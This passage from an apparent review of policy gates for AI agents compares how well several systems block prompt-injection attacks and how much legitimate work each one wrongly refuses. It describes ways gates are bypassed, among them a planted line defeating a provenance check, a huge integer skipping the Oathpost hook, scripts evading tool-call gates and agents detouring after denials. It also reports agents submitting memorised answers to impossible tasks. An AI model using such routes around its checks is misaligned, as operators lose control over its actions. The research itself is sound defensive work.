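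When given the full policy, the judge flagged 14 more calls under clauses the checker does not cover, such as the rule against changing a trip's destination. The compiler had also found rules in only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop policy's 12. The 2.6 percent figure therefore measures compliance with 16 clauses, not the whole policy.

Such gaps matter more because the NOMOS gate does not use default deny. If a clause was overlooked, the gate allows any call that only that clause would forbid, and its log shows nothing unusual.

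Hand-written rules did not produce better results in this test. The agent completed 42.8 percent of airline tasks with the team's 16 hand-written rules as the gate, 47.6 percent with the 10 compiled rules, and 46.4 percent with the frontier model's set. The company has published its rules, policies and checker but not the compiler, so other researchers can inspect the rules but not reproduce the compilation.

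### Legitimate work that the rules block

The number of wrong refusals depends heavily on how the confirmation clause is read. When Yu and colleagues replayed the successful airline and shop runs, the gate would have refused 109 calls. On the strict reading, at least 4 of these refusals were wrong, all because of the basic economy rule. On the milder reading, another 48 were wrong because the customer had already approved the changes together, which brings the total to nearly half.

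The harm was greatest for agents that act on what they read. AgentDojo includes tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging program, and the compiler's first set of rules for them had one of the defects described above. A rule against unknown recipients checked an argument called "recipient", which most of the Slack tools do not have, so the rule never fired for those tools. Attackers succeeded in 15 of 105 runs. Resolve's repair replaced the condition with a broader one that checks every target, including channels and web addresses, and blocks any that the user did not name.

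After the repair no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent without any gate. A typical Slack task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user never types the article's address, so the agent has to find it in a message, just as it would find an attacker's address, and the rule cannot distinguish the two. The earlier 57.1 percent was therefore partly due to the rule not working.

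The table compares the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks completed under NOMOS and under two sets of rules for FORGE:

| Rules | Tasks | No gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| NOMOS | Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| NOMOS | Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| NOMOS | Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| FORGE, checks where each target came from | All four | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, restricts actions after untrusted text | All four | 83.7% | 33.2% |

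NOMOS and FORGE ran with different agent models and attacks, so their rows are not directly comparable. The losses on travel and banking could be due to chance. The two FORGE rows, however, come from the same agent, and both sets of rules cut successful attacks from 14.1 percent to below 1 percent. The first set allowed almost twice as much legitimate work because it checked each target separately, while the second treated everything the agent did after reading untrusted text as suspect.

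These tests probably overstate the loss for agents that can talk to their users. AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and no chance to ask questions. In a real conversation, the agent could ask the user to approve the address it had found. But Slack tasks involve many such addresses, so users might start approving them without looking, as Citigroup's trader did with warnings.

### Other policy compilers

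FORGE also uses a language model to translate a policy, but into Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. This lets a rule follow a chain of events, for example to block an email whose contents depend on both a secret file and an untrusted document. Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy's text, but they say the translation has no formal guarantee. Kang and colleagues found that the published airline rules use keyword lists to interpret the customer's messages, so the rules can fail when a customer phrases something unexpectedly.

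Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models' average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the shop tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most on the airline tasks, while Gemini's score fell slightly. The gate refused at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68.

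*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate method, formal verification. A model writes a Python function for the policy, along with a formal statement of what must be true before and after it runs. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the statement. Because a model wrote the statement, a person still has to confirm that it matches the policy. When the gate runs, another model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. The proof covers only the function, so the gate can still make the wrong decision if that model misreads a fact.

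The proof also made no measurable difference to the attack results. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the researchers added the verification step. A simple guard, in which a model judged each action against the policy, also stopped every attack. But the agent completed more of its legitimate tasks with VeriGuard (63.3 percent) than with the simple guard (40.2 percent).

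ToolGuard, which made two of three agents worse in the tests by Kang and colleagues, takes a more conventional approach. It compiles a policy into separate guard code for each tool (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*). According to *NOMOS*, the compiler rewrites the code until it passes tests based on model-generated examples. Such tests catch programming errors, but if the model misunderstood the policy, its examples may contain the same misunderstanding.

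The language can also be Cedar, whose analyser finds contradictory rules and rules that can never apply. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, combine this analysis with a second model that judges whether the rules match the original instructions. They started from an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. When they replayed recorded runs, their rules blocked all 89 ordinary runs in which an agent with the benchmark's standard tools had tried to change a record.

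Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, but a gate that refused every change would get the same score. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change. A live agent might have learned to do both after a refusal, but the replay could not show this. The researchers did not measure how much useful work an agent could still do, but they warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict.

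*AutoCedar* (2026) reports that its compiled policies were logically equivalent to reference versions in 89 percent of 200 cases, compared with 66 percent when the same model wrote the Cedar directly. Equivalence is a stricter test than blocking, because a policy also fails if it refuses something the reference allows. About one policy in nine still differed, so a company would need someone to review the compiled rules before enforcing them.

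## LeanGuard: proved rules and what agents do after a denial

A gate can apply its rules exactly and still leave an agent stuck, as NOMOS did when it refused to let an agent retry a booking after a formatting mistake. The LeanGuard team, mostly at Case Western Reserve University, proved that their gate's decisions match its rules and recorded what agents did after a refusal. *LEANGUARD* (November 2026) describes policies for the three τ²-bench companies. The policies are written in Lean, the language that Cedar's developers used for their model. A language model drafted the 45 rules, and people corrected them by hand.

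### Rules about earlier events

Many of these rules depend on what has already happened. LeanGuard therefore keeps a history of events and has three operators for referring to it:

| Operator | True if | Example for a shop |
|---|---|---|
| previous p | p held at the event just before | Cancel an order only if the agent's last step on it was to look it up |
| once p | p held at some earlier event | Change an order only if the agent has read its status |
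| p since q | q held at some event, and p at every event after it | Exchange an item only if its price has stayed the same since the customer confirmed |

The example for "once" comes from LeanGuard's retail policy, and the other two illustrate how a shop could use the operators. In symbols, with t for the latest event in the history, the third operator is

(p since q) ⟺ there is an event s ≤ t such that q(s), and p(j) for every j with s < j ≤ t

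A rule can restrict an operator to events about the same customer, conversation or order, so looking up one order does not count as looking up another. It can also set a time window, such as accepting a confirmation only if it is less than ten minutes old.

LeanGuard adds an approved call to the history before the tool runs, so a rule that allows one refund per coat also stops a second refund sent at the same moment. If the payment service's reply is lost, the first refund still counts, so the rule blocks a retry.

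A policy in *Sapien* (2026) instead describes the allowed sequences of tool calls, and the gate refuses any call that does not continue one of them. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies its rules while the model is still generating the call.

All of these need a reliable record of the past. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs, including one that requires an earlier approval for any destructive action. The rules fired in 70.1 percent of successful attacks but also in 29.3 percent of harmless runs, because the recordings contained no approvals and the rules could react only to the type of action. Rules that checked where a recipient's details came from were better at telling attacks from harmless runs. However, a single planted line of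 text defeated a simple version of that check in at least 94 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it fixed the problem.

### When LeanGuard allows a call

A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rules. Permits and forbid rules work as they do in Cedar. Requirements are preconditions, such as the customer's confirmation. LeanGuard allows a call if it satisfies at least one permit and every requirement, no forbid rule applies, and no relevant rule produces an error. Let c be the proposed call together with the trusted facts and the history, and let P, R and F be the permits, requirements and forbid rules that apply to it:

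allow(c) ⟺ (∃ p ∈ P: p(c)) ∧ (∀ r ∈ R: r(c)) ∧ (∀ f ∈ F: ¬f(c)) ∧ errorfree(c)

The last term makes the gate fail closed when data are missing. In both Cedar and Rego, a rule that forbids refunds on old orders can let a refund through if the order has no date. LeanGuard treats the missing date as an error rather than as a false condition, and refuses the call.

LeanGuard also produces false blocks for reasons unrelated to the policy. In the τ²-bench tests, it stopped 72 calls because the component that supplies its facts could not handle the precision of some prices.

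### What the proof covers

The main theorem is that, for every policy and every context c, if LeanGuard returns "allow", then c satisfies the formula above. The formula's operators are defined independently in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. LeanGuard also runs a tool only after allowing the call.

A gate that refused everything would also satisfy this theorem, so the team also proved that the gate allows every call that satisfies the formula. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so checking them does not slow individual decisions. LeanGuard runs the same Lean definitions that its proofs cover, whereas Cedar's proofs cover a separate model.

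The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The facts that LeanGuard receives match the company's real records.
- Every consequential call passes through LeanGuard.
- Someone has reviewed the rules and found that they express the right policy.

Palumbo and colleagues make equivalent assumptions for FORGE. These assumptions are also three of the four conditions for closing an action path, so the proof rules out a faulty evaluator but leaves the company to meet those three conditions.

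Two of these assumptions did not hold in the experiments. First, two of the rules were stricter than the benchmark's written policy, and they accounted for 164 refusals on their own. Second, the proof does not cover how a customer's words become a record of consent. In the tests, a language model created this record by simulating a confirmation screen, and the record was sometimes wrong.

### Results with five models

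The team tested five small Qwen models from Alibaba, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They are meant partly for use on a company's or customer's own devices. Each model attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: with no guard, with a guard that returned only a notice that the call had not run (a bare denial), and with a guard that added the failed rule and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange" (an explained denial).

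Across the two guarded conditions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. The team sorted them into five kinds:

| Kind of call | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Calling a tool the agent does not have | 551 |
| Wrong state | Returning an order that has not arrived | 157 |
| Wrong sequence | Changing a reservation before looking it up | 411 |
| No authority | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
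| Prohibited | Cancelling a ticket that does not qualify | 313 |

The counts add up to more than 1,702 because some calls broke several rules. Nearly all the invalid calls came from phone-company agents that tried to use tools on the customer's own phone. Similar calls in the unguarded runs never changed anything, so blocking them prevented no harm.

Without the guard, at least 33 forbidden calls changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably higher, because the team could not check afterwards whether customers had consented, and missing confirmations were among the most common reasons for a refusal. With the guard, no forbidden call ran, but this follows from the design, since the same rules decided which calls to block and which to count as violations.

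The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Model | No guard | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Bare denials lowered success by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). With explained denials, success fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. The losses were mostly in the shop tasks, perhaps partly because one of the two overly strict rules limited how often an agent could modify an order.

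### Why a second model still found violations

The team also used Qwen3.8-27B to judge whether the agent in each run had broken the written policy. It flagged 9.7 percent of unguarded runs, 5.6 percent of runs with bare denials and 6.5 percent of runs with explained denials. The difference between the two guarded figures could be due to chance.

The judge flagged 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed. In 108 of them, LeanGuard had a relevant rule, but the judge assessed the facts differently. For example, it flagged calls in which agents switched on roaming for customers whose phones were abroad. LeanGuard had the phone's location, while the judge had only the conversation. Most of the 108 cases were about whether the customer had agreed to a change. The judge was sometimes right about this, as when the simulated confirmation screen left out a customer's limit on the payment.

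Another 69 flagged calls concerned behaviour that LeanGuard had no rule for, such as transferring a customer to a human too early. The remaining five calls only read data. A judge can therefore disagree with a correct proof, because the two may use different facts or cover different parts of the policy. This judge is also poorly suited to settle such disagreements, since it was one of the five models under test and graded its own runs.

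### What agents did after a refusal

Agents with bare denials often just tried again. Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls in pursuit of 141 different actions, or almost two attempts per action. Explanations reduced this:

| | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refusals followed by the same call, refused again | 30% | 22% |
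| Refused actions later carried out correctly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The last row counts recoveries, in which the agent met the missing requirement and LeanGuard then allowed the action. For example, an agent might ask the customer to confirm an exchange and then repeat the call. The rise from 5.5 to 9.1 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

Even 9.1 percent looks low, but many of the refused calls should never have gone through. The team sorted 1,613 refusals by what the agent should have done next:

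| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool of its own instead of the customer's | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different arguments | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 344 cases, the agent should have dropped the action, but doing so does not count as a recovery. Switching to the right tool may not have counted either, because the agent never carried out the refused action.

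Agents completed about three quarters of the tasks in which they recovered from a refusal, with or without explanations, and about 35 percent of those in which they did not recover. The explanations seem to have helped by making recovery more common.

Qwen3.8-27B recovered more often with explanations (10 times, up from 3) but completed fewer tasks. The drop is probably due to chance, because 35 of the 43 tasks it solved with bare denials but not with explanations had no denials in the run with explanations. The customer, played by another model, had taken the conversation in a different direction. The same randomness affects the other four models' gains, so the overall rise in task success from 68.9 to 70.9 percent is weak evidence that explanations help.

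### Repairing a call automatically

When only the arguments of a call are wrong, LeanGuard's repair program tries up to 32 edits and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. If an account has spent 60 dollars of a 100-dollar budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the program can suggest 40.

LeanGuard found a repair for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by an action's arguments, usually in about two milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

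The team ran this search on recorded refusals after the tests, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those. It completed only 7 of the other 66. Receiving the repairs might therefore have helped, but an agent that finds the right arguments by itself is also more likely to be doing well in other ways.

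The proof shows only that the policy allows the repaired call, which the customer may not want. Someone who asked for a refund on a gift card, for example, may not want it on an old credit card. A person has to define in advance which edits preserve the customer's intention, and a shop should ask the customer again before using a repaired call. The repaired call also has to pass the gate like any other.

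### Whether to state the reason

Another experiment supports explaining denials. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reran 70 attacked AgentDojo and AgentDyn cases with three kinds of refusal. When the refusal stated the reason, agents went on to complete the user's task in 50 percent of cases and ran into a second refusal in 56 percent. The corresponding figures were 32.5 and 70 percent after a general "tool call denied", and 34.9 and 77 percent after a silent refusal. The samples are small, but the effect is in the same direction as LeanGuard's.

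Explaining a denial helps little if the agent cannot use the explanation. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, using the same model as both agent and checker. The checker criticised each call it rejected, but agents completed at most 21 percent of the runs in which they were blocked, and almost none in the harder shop tasks. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. If the checker rejected three attempts in a row, the third went through anyway. By contrast, the stronger models that Palumbo and colleagues tested completed most of the airline tasks in which FORGE refused a call.

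An explanation can also do harm. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that agents often get around a refusal when the message suggests another way to finish the task. A refusal should therefore name the missing requirement without suggesting another way to get the same effect. LeanGuard's hint to ask the customer for confirmation meets that standard, because following the hint satisfies the rule.

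Stating the reason for a denial also reveals part of the policy to anyone manipulating the agent. This matters little if the gate uses trusted facts, since a customer who learns of the 30-day limit still cannot change the order's date. It matters more if the model supplies the date. Except in that case, the evidence favours stating the reason. A bare refusal is no harder for the gate to enforce, but it leads to more repeated calls.

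Makers of coding agents already give a blocked agent more than a refusal. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, sends the agent an explanation and reports that only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a similar arrangement, in which the blocked agent looks for a different approach and the user gets a prompt if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. Another option, used in *Environment Steering* (2026), is to return the failed rule along with the records from which the agent should take its arguments.

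### A policy that allowed only reading

LeanGuard also uses DTap, a benchmark that tests agents against attacks in settings such as travel, finance and medicine. The agents were allowed to read public data and the customer's own records, but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the person giving the instructions is the attacker, fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. For indirect attacks, which are hidden in what the agent reads, it fell from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

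The loss depended on whether the work required changes:

| Setting | Legitimate tasks, no guard | With guard | Direct attacks, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Medicine | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |

The policy suited phone-company tasks because they rarely needed a change. A travel agent that cannot make bookings is useless even if it resists attacks well. In medicine, the guard blocked agents from registering patients, and most later steps then failed because the patients were not registered.

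Agents solved 1,918 legitimate cases without LeanGuard but failed them with it, nearly all because of missing permissions. In 992 of these cases, the first action LeanGuard blocked was registering a patient, and in 810 it was some other change that nobody had permitted. Only 103 began with a refusal over missing data or an action that LeanGuard couldn't analyse. The formula and its proof worked as intended throughout, so the failures came from a policy stricter than the work required. A company would need to permit the specific changes that each job involves, which would probably raise the attack figures.

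### Coding agents under stricter policies

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off on stronger models. They gave 12 coding agents 89 programming tasks under three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agents had full control of the machine. The second removed their administrator rights. The third also limited them to 205 approved internet domains and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced the limits, so a blocked agent received only an ordinary error message.

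Every agent did worse at the strictest level. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21 percent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 18.0 points and 16 percent. Because the effects differed by agent, a company that chose its agent from unrestricted tests could pick the wrong one for its own policy.

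Seven tasks were impossible at the strictest level because the policy forbade something that the task itself required, such as installing a program in a protected folder. The other 82 had these results:

| Restrictions | Solved | Out of time | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Also limited network and files | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

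Removing administrator rights caused about three quarters of the loss. The agents rarely gave up but spent more time and money looking for another way. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks where the model's typical cost had roughly tripled. In nearly every case, the extra cost came from a workaround within the rules, such as building software from source.

How often agents repeated a blocked action depended on the error. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked attempts, and one run recorded 171, though some of these were automatic retries by installation programs. Agents did not repeat an action after an error that looked final, such as a failed write to a read-only folder. A gate's message could therefore make clear whether a refusal is final or the agent can do something about it.

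Persistence can also end in a false success. One of the seven impossible tasks required agents to download a dataset and count its tokens. In 13 runs the agent submitted the exact expected number anyway, and the benchmark marked it correct. The researchers suspect the models had memorised the answer.

The researchers also found a way to predict which tasks a policy will make harder for agents. Before looking at the agents' results, they ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy. On tasks where the benchmark's solution still worked, the agents' success rate only fell from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On tasks where it failed but another solution existed, the rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. A company can run the same test with jobs that its staff completed properly, much as the NOMOS team replayed recorded conversations. On DTap, such a replay would have shown that a read-only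 policy rules out every booking before any agent ran.

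## One policy enforced at four places: the Oathpost tests

LeanGuard's proof assumes that every consequential call reaches the gate with the right facts. Shaw tested how well this assumption holds for Oathpost, which can intercept an agent's tool calls at four points and sends them all to one decision point. An operator who writes one policy expects it to work the same way at all four.

### What each interception point receives

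| Interception point | Position | What it receives | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | In the agent's own code, around each tool | Every argument and the tool's definition, but no network destination | 39.5 ms |
| Gateway | In front of a tool server | The tool's name and arguments | 91.8 ms |
| Proxy | On the agent's network connection | The destination and the main fields of the message | 54.7 ms |
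| Hook | In a coding agent, before each tool call | The tool's name and input, plus a file path or web address for the agent's built-in tools | 43.9 ms |

The times come from one laptop, so the order matters more than the figures.

A rule can use only the facts that arrive with the call. Suppose an operator lets an agent send data only to the company's own servers and enforces this at the gateway. Unless the operator has configured the gateway to work out where a tool will send its data, the call reaches the decision point with no destination. Oathpost then marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call, even though the rule is a list of permitted destinations. LeanGuard, by contrast, refuses a call when a rule lacks a fact it needs.

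The audit log records that the rule did not apply, but someone has to read the log to find out. Shaw advises operators to check that every rule they rely on can fire at each interception point they use.

### Comparing the answers

Someone normally has to work out the right answer to each test. Differential testing, which Cedar's developers used on two versions of their engine, avoids this by comparing the answers of systems that should behave alike. It can't detect a mistake that all the systems share.

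Shaw used the wrapper as the baseline. For each other interception point m, and every case c that m can carry, the test requires

outcome(m, c) = outcome(wrapper, c)

The outcome includes the decision, each rule's verdict, and any argument changes the decision point requires, such as removing an access key.

Oathpost came with 186 test cases. Shaw generated another 1,360 from inputs that programs often handle differently, such as very large integers, negative zero, text where a number belongs, look-alike letters, and unusual spellings of network addresses. The decision point could evaluate 1,540 of the combined cases:

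| Interception point | Compared with wrapper | Same outcome | Could not carry | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 345 | 345 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Proxy | 1,173 | 1,173 | 367 | 0 |
| Hook | 347 | 347 | 1,188 | 5 |

The results matched in all 1,865 comparisons in each of three runs. The same decision point made every decision, so the comparisons tested only whether each interception point passed requests on correctly and acted on the decisions.

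The test could not send 1,188 of the 1,540 cases (77 percent) through the hook to the decision point without changing them. More than half of the generated cases varied the network destination, so the percentage depends heavily on which cases Shaw chose to generate and does not mean that 77 percent of an agent's actions escape the hook.

Much of the gap also came from the test adapters, the programs that feed cases to each interception point. The hook's adapter presented every tool as external, although the hook can work out a path or address for the coding agent's own file and web tools. This accounts for 857 of the 1,188 cases. The other 331 come from limits of the hook itself, which cannot report, for example, when a caller's credentials expire. For the gateway, the adapter accounts for 878 of 1,195 cases. Rules about destinations are therefore mostly untested at the hook and the gateway.

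### The integer that skipped the decision point

The five cases without a decision all came from the hook's defect with integers of magnitude 2⁵³ or more. In one of them, the policy limited a search of company filings to 100 results and the call requested 10³⁰. The wrapper, gateway and proxy all passed the call to the decision point, which denied it and recorded the denial, but the hook never sent the call there.

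Before contacting the decision point, the hook checks that the input is no larger than 4 mebibytes. It measures the size by writing the input out in a strict format that accepts only integers between −(2⁵³ − 1) and 2⁵³ − 1, the range that ordinary floating-point numbers represent exactly. An integer outside that range makes the write fail, and the hook treats any write failure as "too large". The hook's programmer assumed that the decision point would also reject these inputs, but it accepts them.

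Shaw then tested the hook alone, with a stand-in decision point that denied everything:

| Integer in the call | Session that fails closed | Session that fails open |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ − 1 | Refused and recorded | Refused and recorded |
| 2⁵³ | Refused, no record | Not stopped, no record |

In the fail-open session, the hook showed the user a message that observe mode was letting the call run, even when the gate was in enforce mode. The coding agent's own permission system could still have stopped the call, but Shaw did not test a real coding agent.

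An agent under an attacker's influence could exploit this defect by adding a huge number to a call that the policy forbids. In a session that fails closed, the defect instead makes the hook refuse even permitted calls if they contain long identification numbers.

Oathpost's original tests missed the defect because none contained such an integer. An earlier check of large numbers had compared only the wrapper and the proxy. Shaw suggests that testers of other gates start with the checks that run before the decision point, since these rest on their own assumptions about what the decision point accepts.

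### Why gates fail open by default

The defect was serious mainly because Oathpost fails open by default, as do other products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users attach hooks that can block a tool call. If the hook crashes, takes too long or doesn't exist because someone mistyped its path, the call normally continues to the agent's usual permission check. A script has to end with exit code 2 to block the call, because Claude Code doesn't treat exit code 1, the conventional signal for failure, as a block. Users can make a hook fail closed with the `onFailure` setting, and can test it by deleting the script and checking that Claude Code refuses the command.

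Failing open can prevent a deadlock. Gatekeeper applies Open Policy Agent rules to changes in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes what could happen if an administrator deleted every machine in a cluster. Gatekeeper runs on those machines, so it would stop too. Kubernetes couldn't add a new machine without Gatekeeper's approval, and Gatekeeper couldn't run without a machine. An administrator can break the deadlock by removing Gatekeeper's registration, because Kubernetes never sends that change to Gatekeeper for approval.

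By default, Gatekeeper avoids the deadlock by failing open and relies on a later audit to find forbidden changes. The audit can find a badly configured program that is still running, but Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* warns that it cannot find deletions, because nothing remains to audit. Operators should therefore at least make a gate fail closed for irreversible actions, and exempt the few actions needed to restart the gate.

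### Comparing requests as well as decisions

Two interception points can give the same decision even if one of them has lost part of the request. Suppose the shop's gateway drops the "reason" argument from every refund call. The shop's policy doesn't mention reasons, so every decision is still correct. If the shop later forbids refunds with the reason "changed my mind", the new rule will never fire at the gateway.

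Shaw simulated such faults by making one interception point at a time drop the arguments from every call. This affected 217 cases across the gateway, proxy and hook. In 120 of them, the outcome differed from the wrapper's. In the other 97, the fault was detectable only by comparing the recorded request with what the caller had sent. When the proxy dropped the destination, comparing outcomes caught the fault in 46 of 131 cases, while comparing requests caught it in all of them.

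The test suite recorded the messages between each interception point and the decision point, and a dummy tool behind the gate recorded whether each call ran. For each call, the suite then checked that the audit log contained exactly one entry and that the entry matched these recordings. Citigroup's tests covered one system at a time and had no such check on what happened between systems.

The suite detected all ten kinds of fault that Shaw introduced, wherever they could make a difference. But the faults came from the suite's own list of things to detect, so a high score was likely.

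### Mutation testing

Mutation testing is a less predictable way to find out how good a set of tests is. A program makes one small change to the code, such as replacing "and" with "or", and runs the tests on the changed copy, called a mutant. If any test result changes, the tests have killed the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives, which may mean that the tests have a gap.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, survive because the change makes no difference to the policy's behavior. If refunds are always in whole dollars, "amount < 501" and "amount <= 500" allow the same refunds, so no test could distinguish them. The survival rate includes these mutants, so it is only an upper limit on the share of faults that the tests would miss.

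Shaw made 149 mutants of the code at the gateway, proxy and hook, and 73 survived. Many of the survivors were in code that the adapters never ran. One real gap was that Oathpost's original tests still passed if the gateway or proxy lost the field that records on whose authority an agent is acting. Some of the generated cases did catch this loss.

The decision point has a further safeguard, because it evaluates every request with two engines, one written in Python and the other Open Policy Agent. If they disagree about which rules a call breaks, the decision point returns no decision. Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and the code they share, of which 343 loaded:

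| Result | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The engines disagreed on at least one case | 228 | 66% |
| An engine or the policy compiler failed | 17 | 5% |
| The engines differed only in changes to arguments | 7 | 2% |
| The engines agreed, but on the wrong answer | 5 | 1% |
| No test noticed | 86 | 25% |

When the engines disagree, the interception point has no decision to act on. If it is set to fail closed, it blocks the call. With Oathpost's default setting, it would presumably let the call through and raise an alert, so an operator who keeps the default loses much of the benefit of a second engine.

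Both engines can also make the same mistake, because they share code that interprets file paths, network addresses and arguments. If that code treated a forbidden path as a permitted one, both engines would allow the call. Only tests for which a person had written the correct answer caught the five mutants of this kind. Another 38 mutants of the shared code survived every test, though some probably behave the same as the original code.

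The decision point also doesn't compare the changes each engine would make to a call's arguments. It uses the Python engine's changes, so a fault in that engine could make it fail to remove an access key from a call.

Shaw's 1,360 generated cases raised the number of engine mutants detected only from 243 to 249. They contain no expected answers, so they cannot show that both engines are wrong. They were more useful at the interception points, where they exposed the integer defect.

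All these results come from one system, and Shaw built it, its test suite, the generated cases and the faults. The raw results are public, but Oathpost's source code is not yet, so others can check the calculations but not repeat the tests. Independent testers might well choose faults that Shaw did not think of.

### Enforcing rules in the operating system

Shaw's tests assume that the action passes an interception point. A coding agent can bypass that point unintentionally. For example, it might write a script that ends with `git commit`, the command that saves changes to the project's history, and run the script later. A gate on tool calls would check only the request to run the script, not the commit the script makes.

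*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open files, start other programs or connect to a network. ActPlane follows the agent and all the programs it starts. Under one rule, taken from a real project, ActPlane ends any `git commit` command the agent starts unless the project's tests have passed since the last code change.

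ActPlane can also track where data has been. If a program reads a file of passwords, ActPlane labels the program, and a rule can then stop it from connecting to an outside server. A "block" rule refuses an action before it happens, while a "kill" rule like the one above ends the program just after the action, so for irreversible actions only a "block" rule is a gate in the sense used here.

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of software projects and had a language model generate five recorded runs for each. Two of the five complied with the rule. The other three broke it, either directly, through a script, or inside a file that looked harmless. An agent then continued each run for up to five steps, and a language model judged the result:

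| Control | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs disturbed, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges each call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Patterns matched against each call | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The three controls on tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but detected almost none of the hidden ones. Overall, they detected 34 to 40 percent of violations, compared with 77 percent for ActPlane.

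ActPlane without explanations detected 75 percent of violations, nearly as many as the full version. It scored low because the test counted a violation as corrected only if the agent then complied with the rule, so the score is misleading if the aim is only to stop an action. Agents usually complied when ActPlane explained the refusal, but usually did not when they received only an error message. This fits LeanGuard's finding that explanations help agents recover.

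ActPlane still interfered with about a quarter of the compliant runs, nearly always because a model had written the rule too broadly. In a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, agents without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74 percent), but it also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

ActPlane has little effect on speed. It added 1.9 percent to the time needed to replay an agent's work and at most 8.4 percent to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel, a much heavier job.

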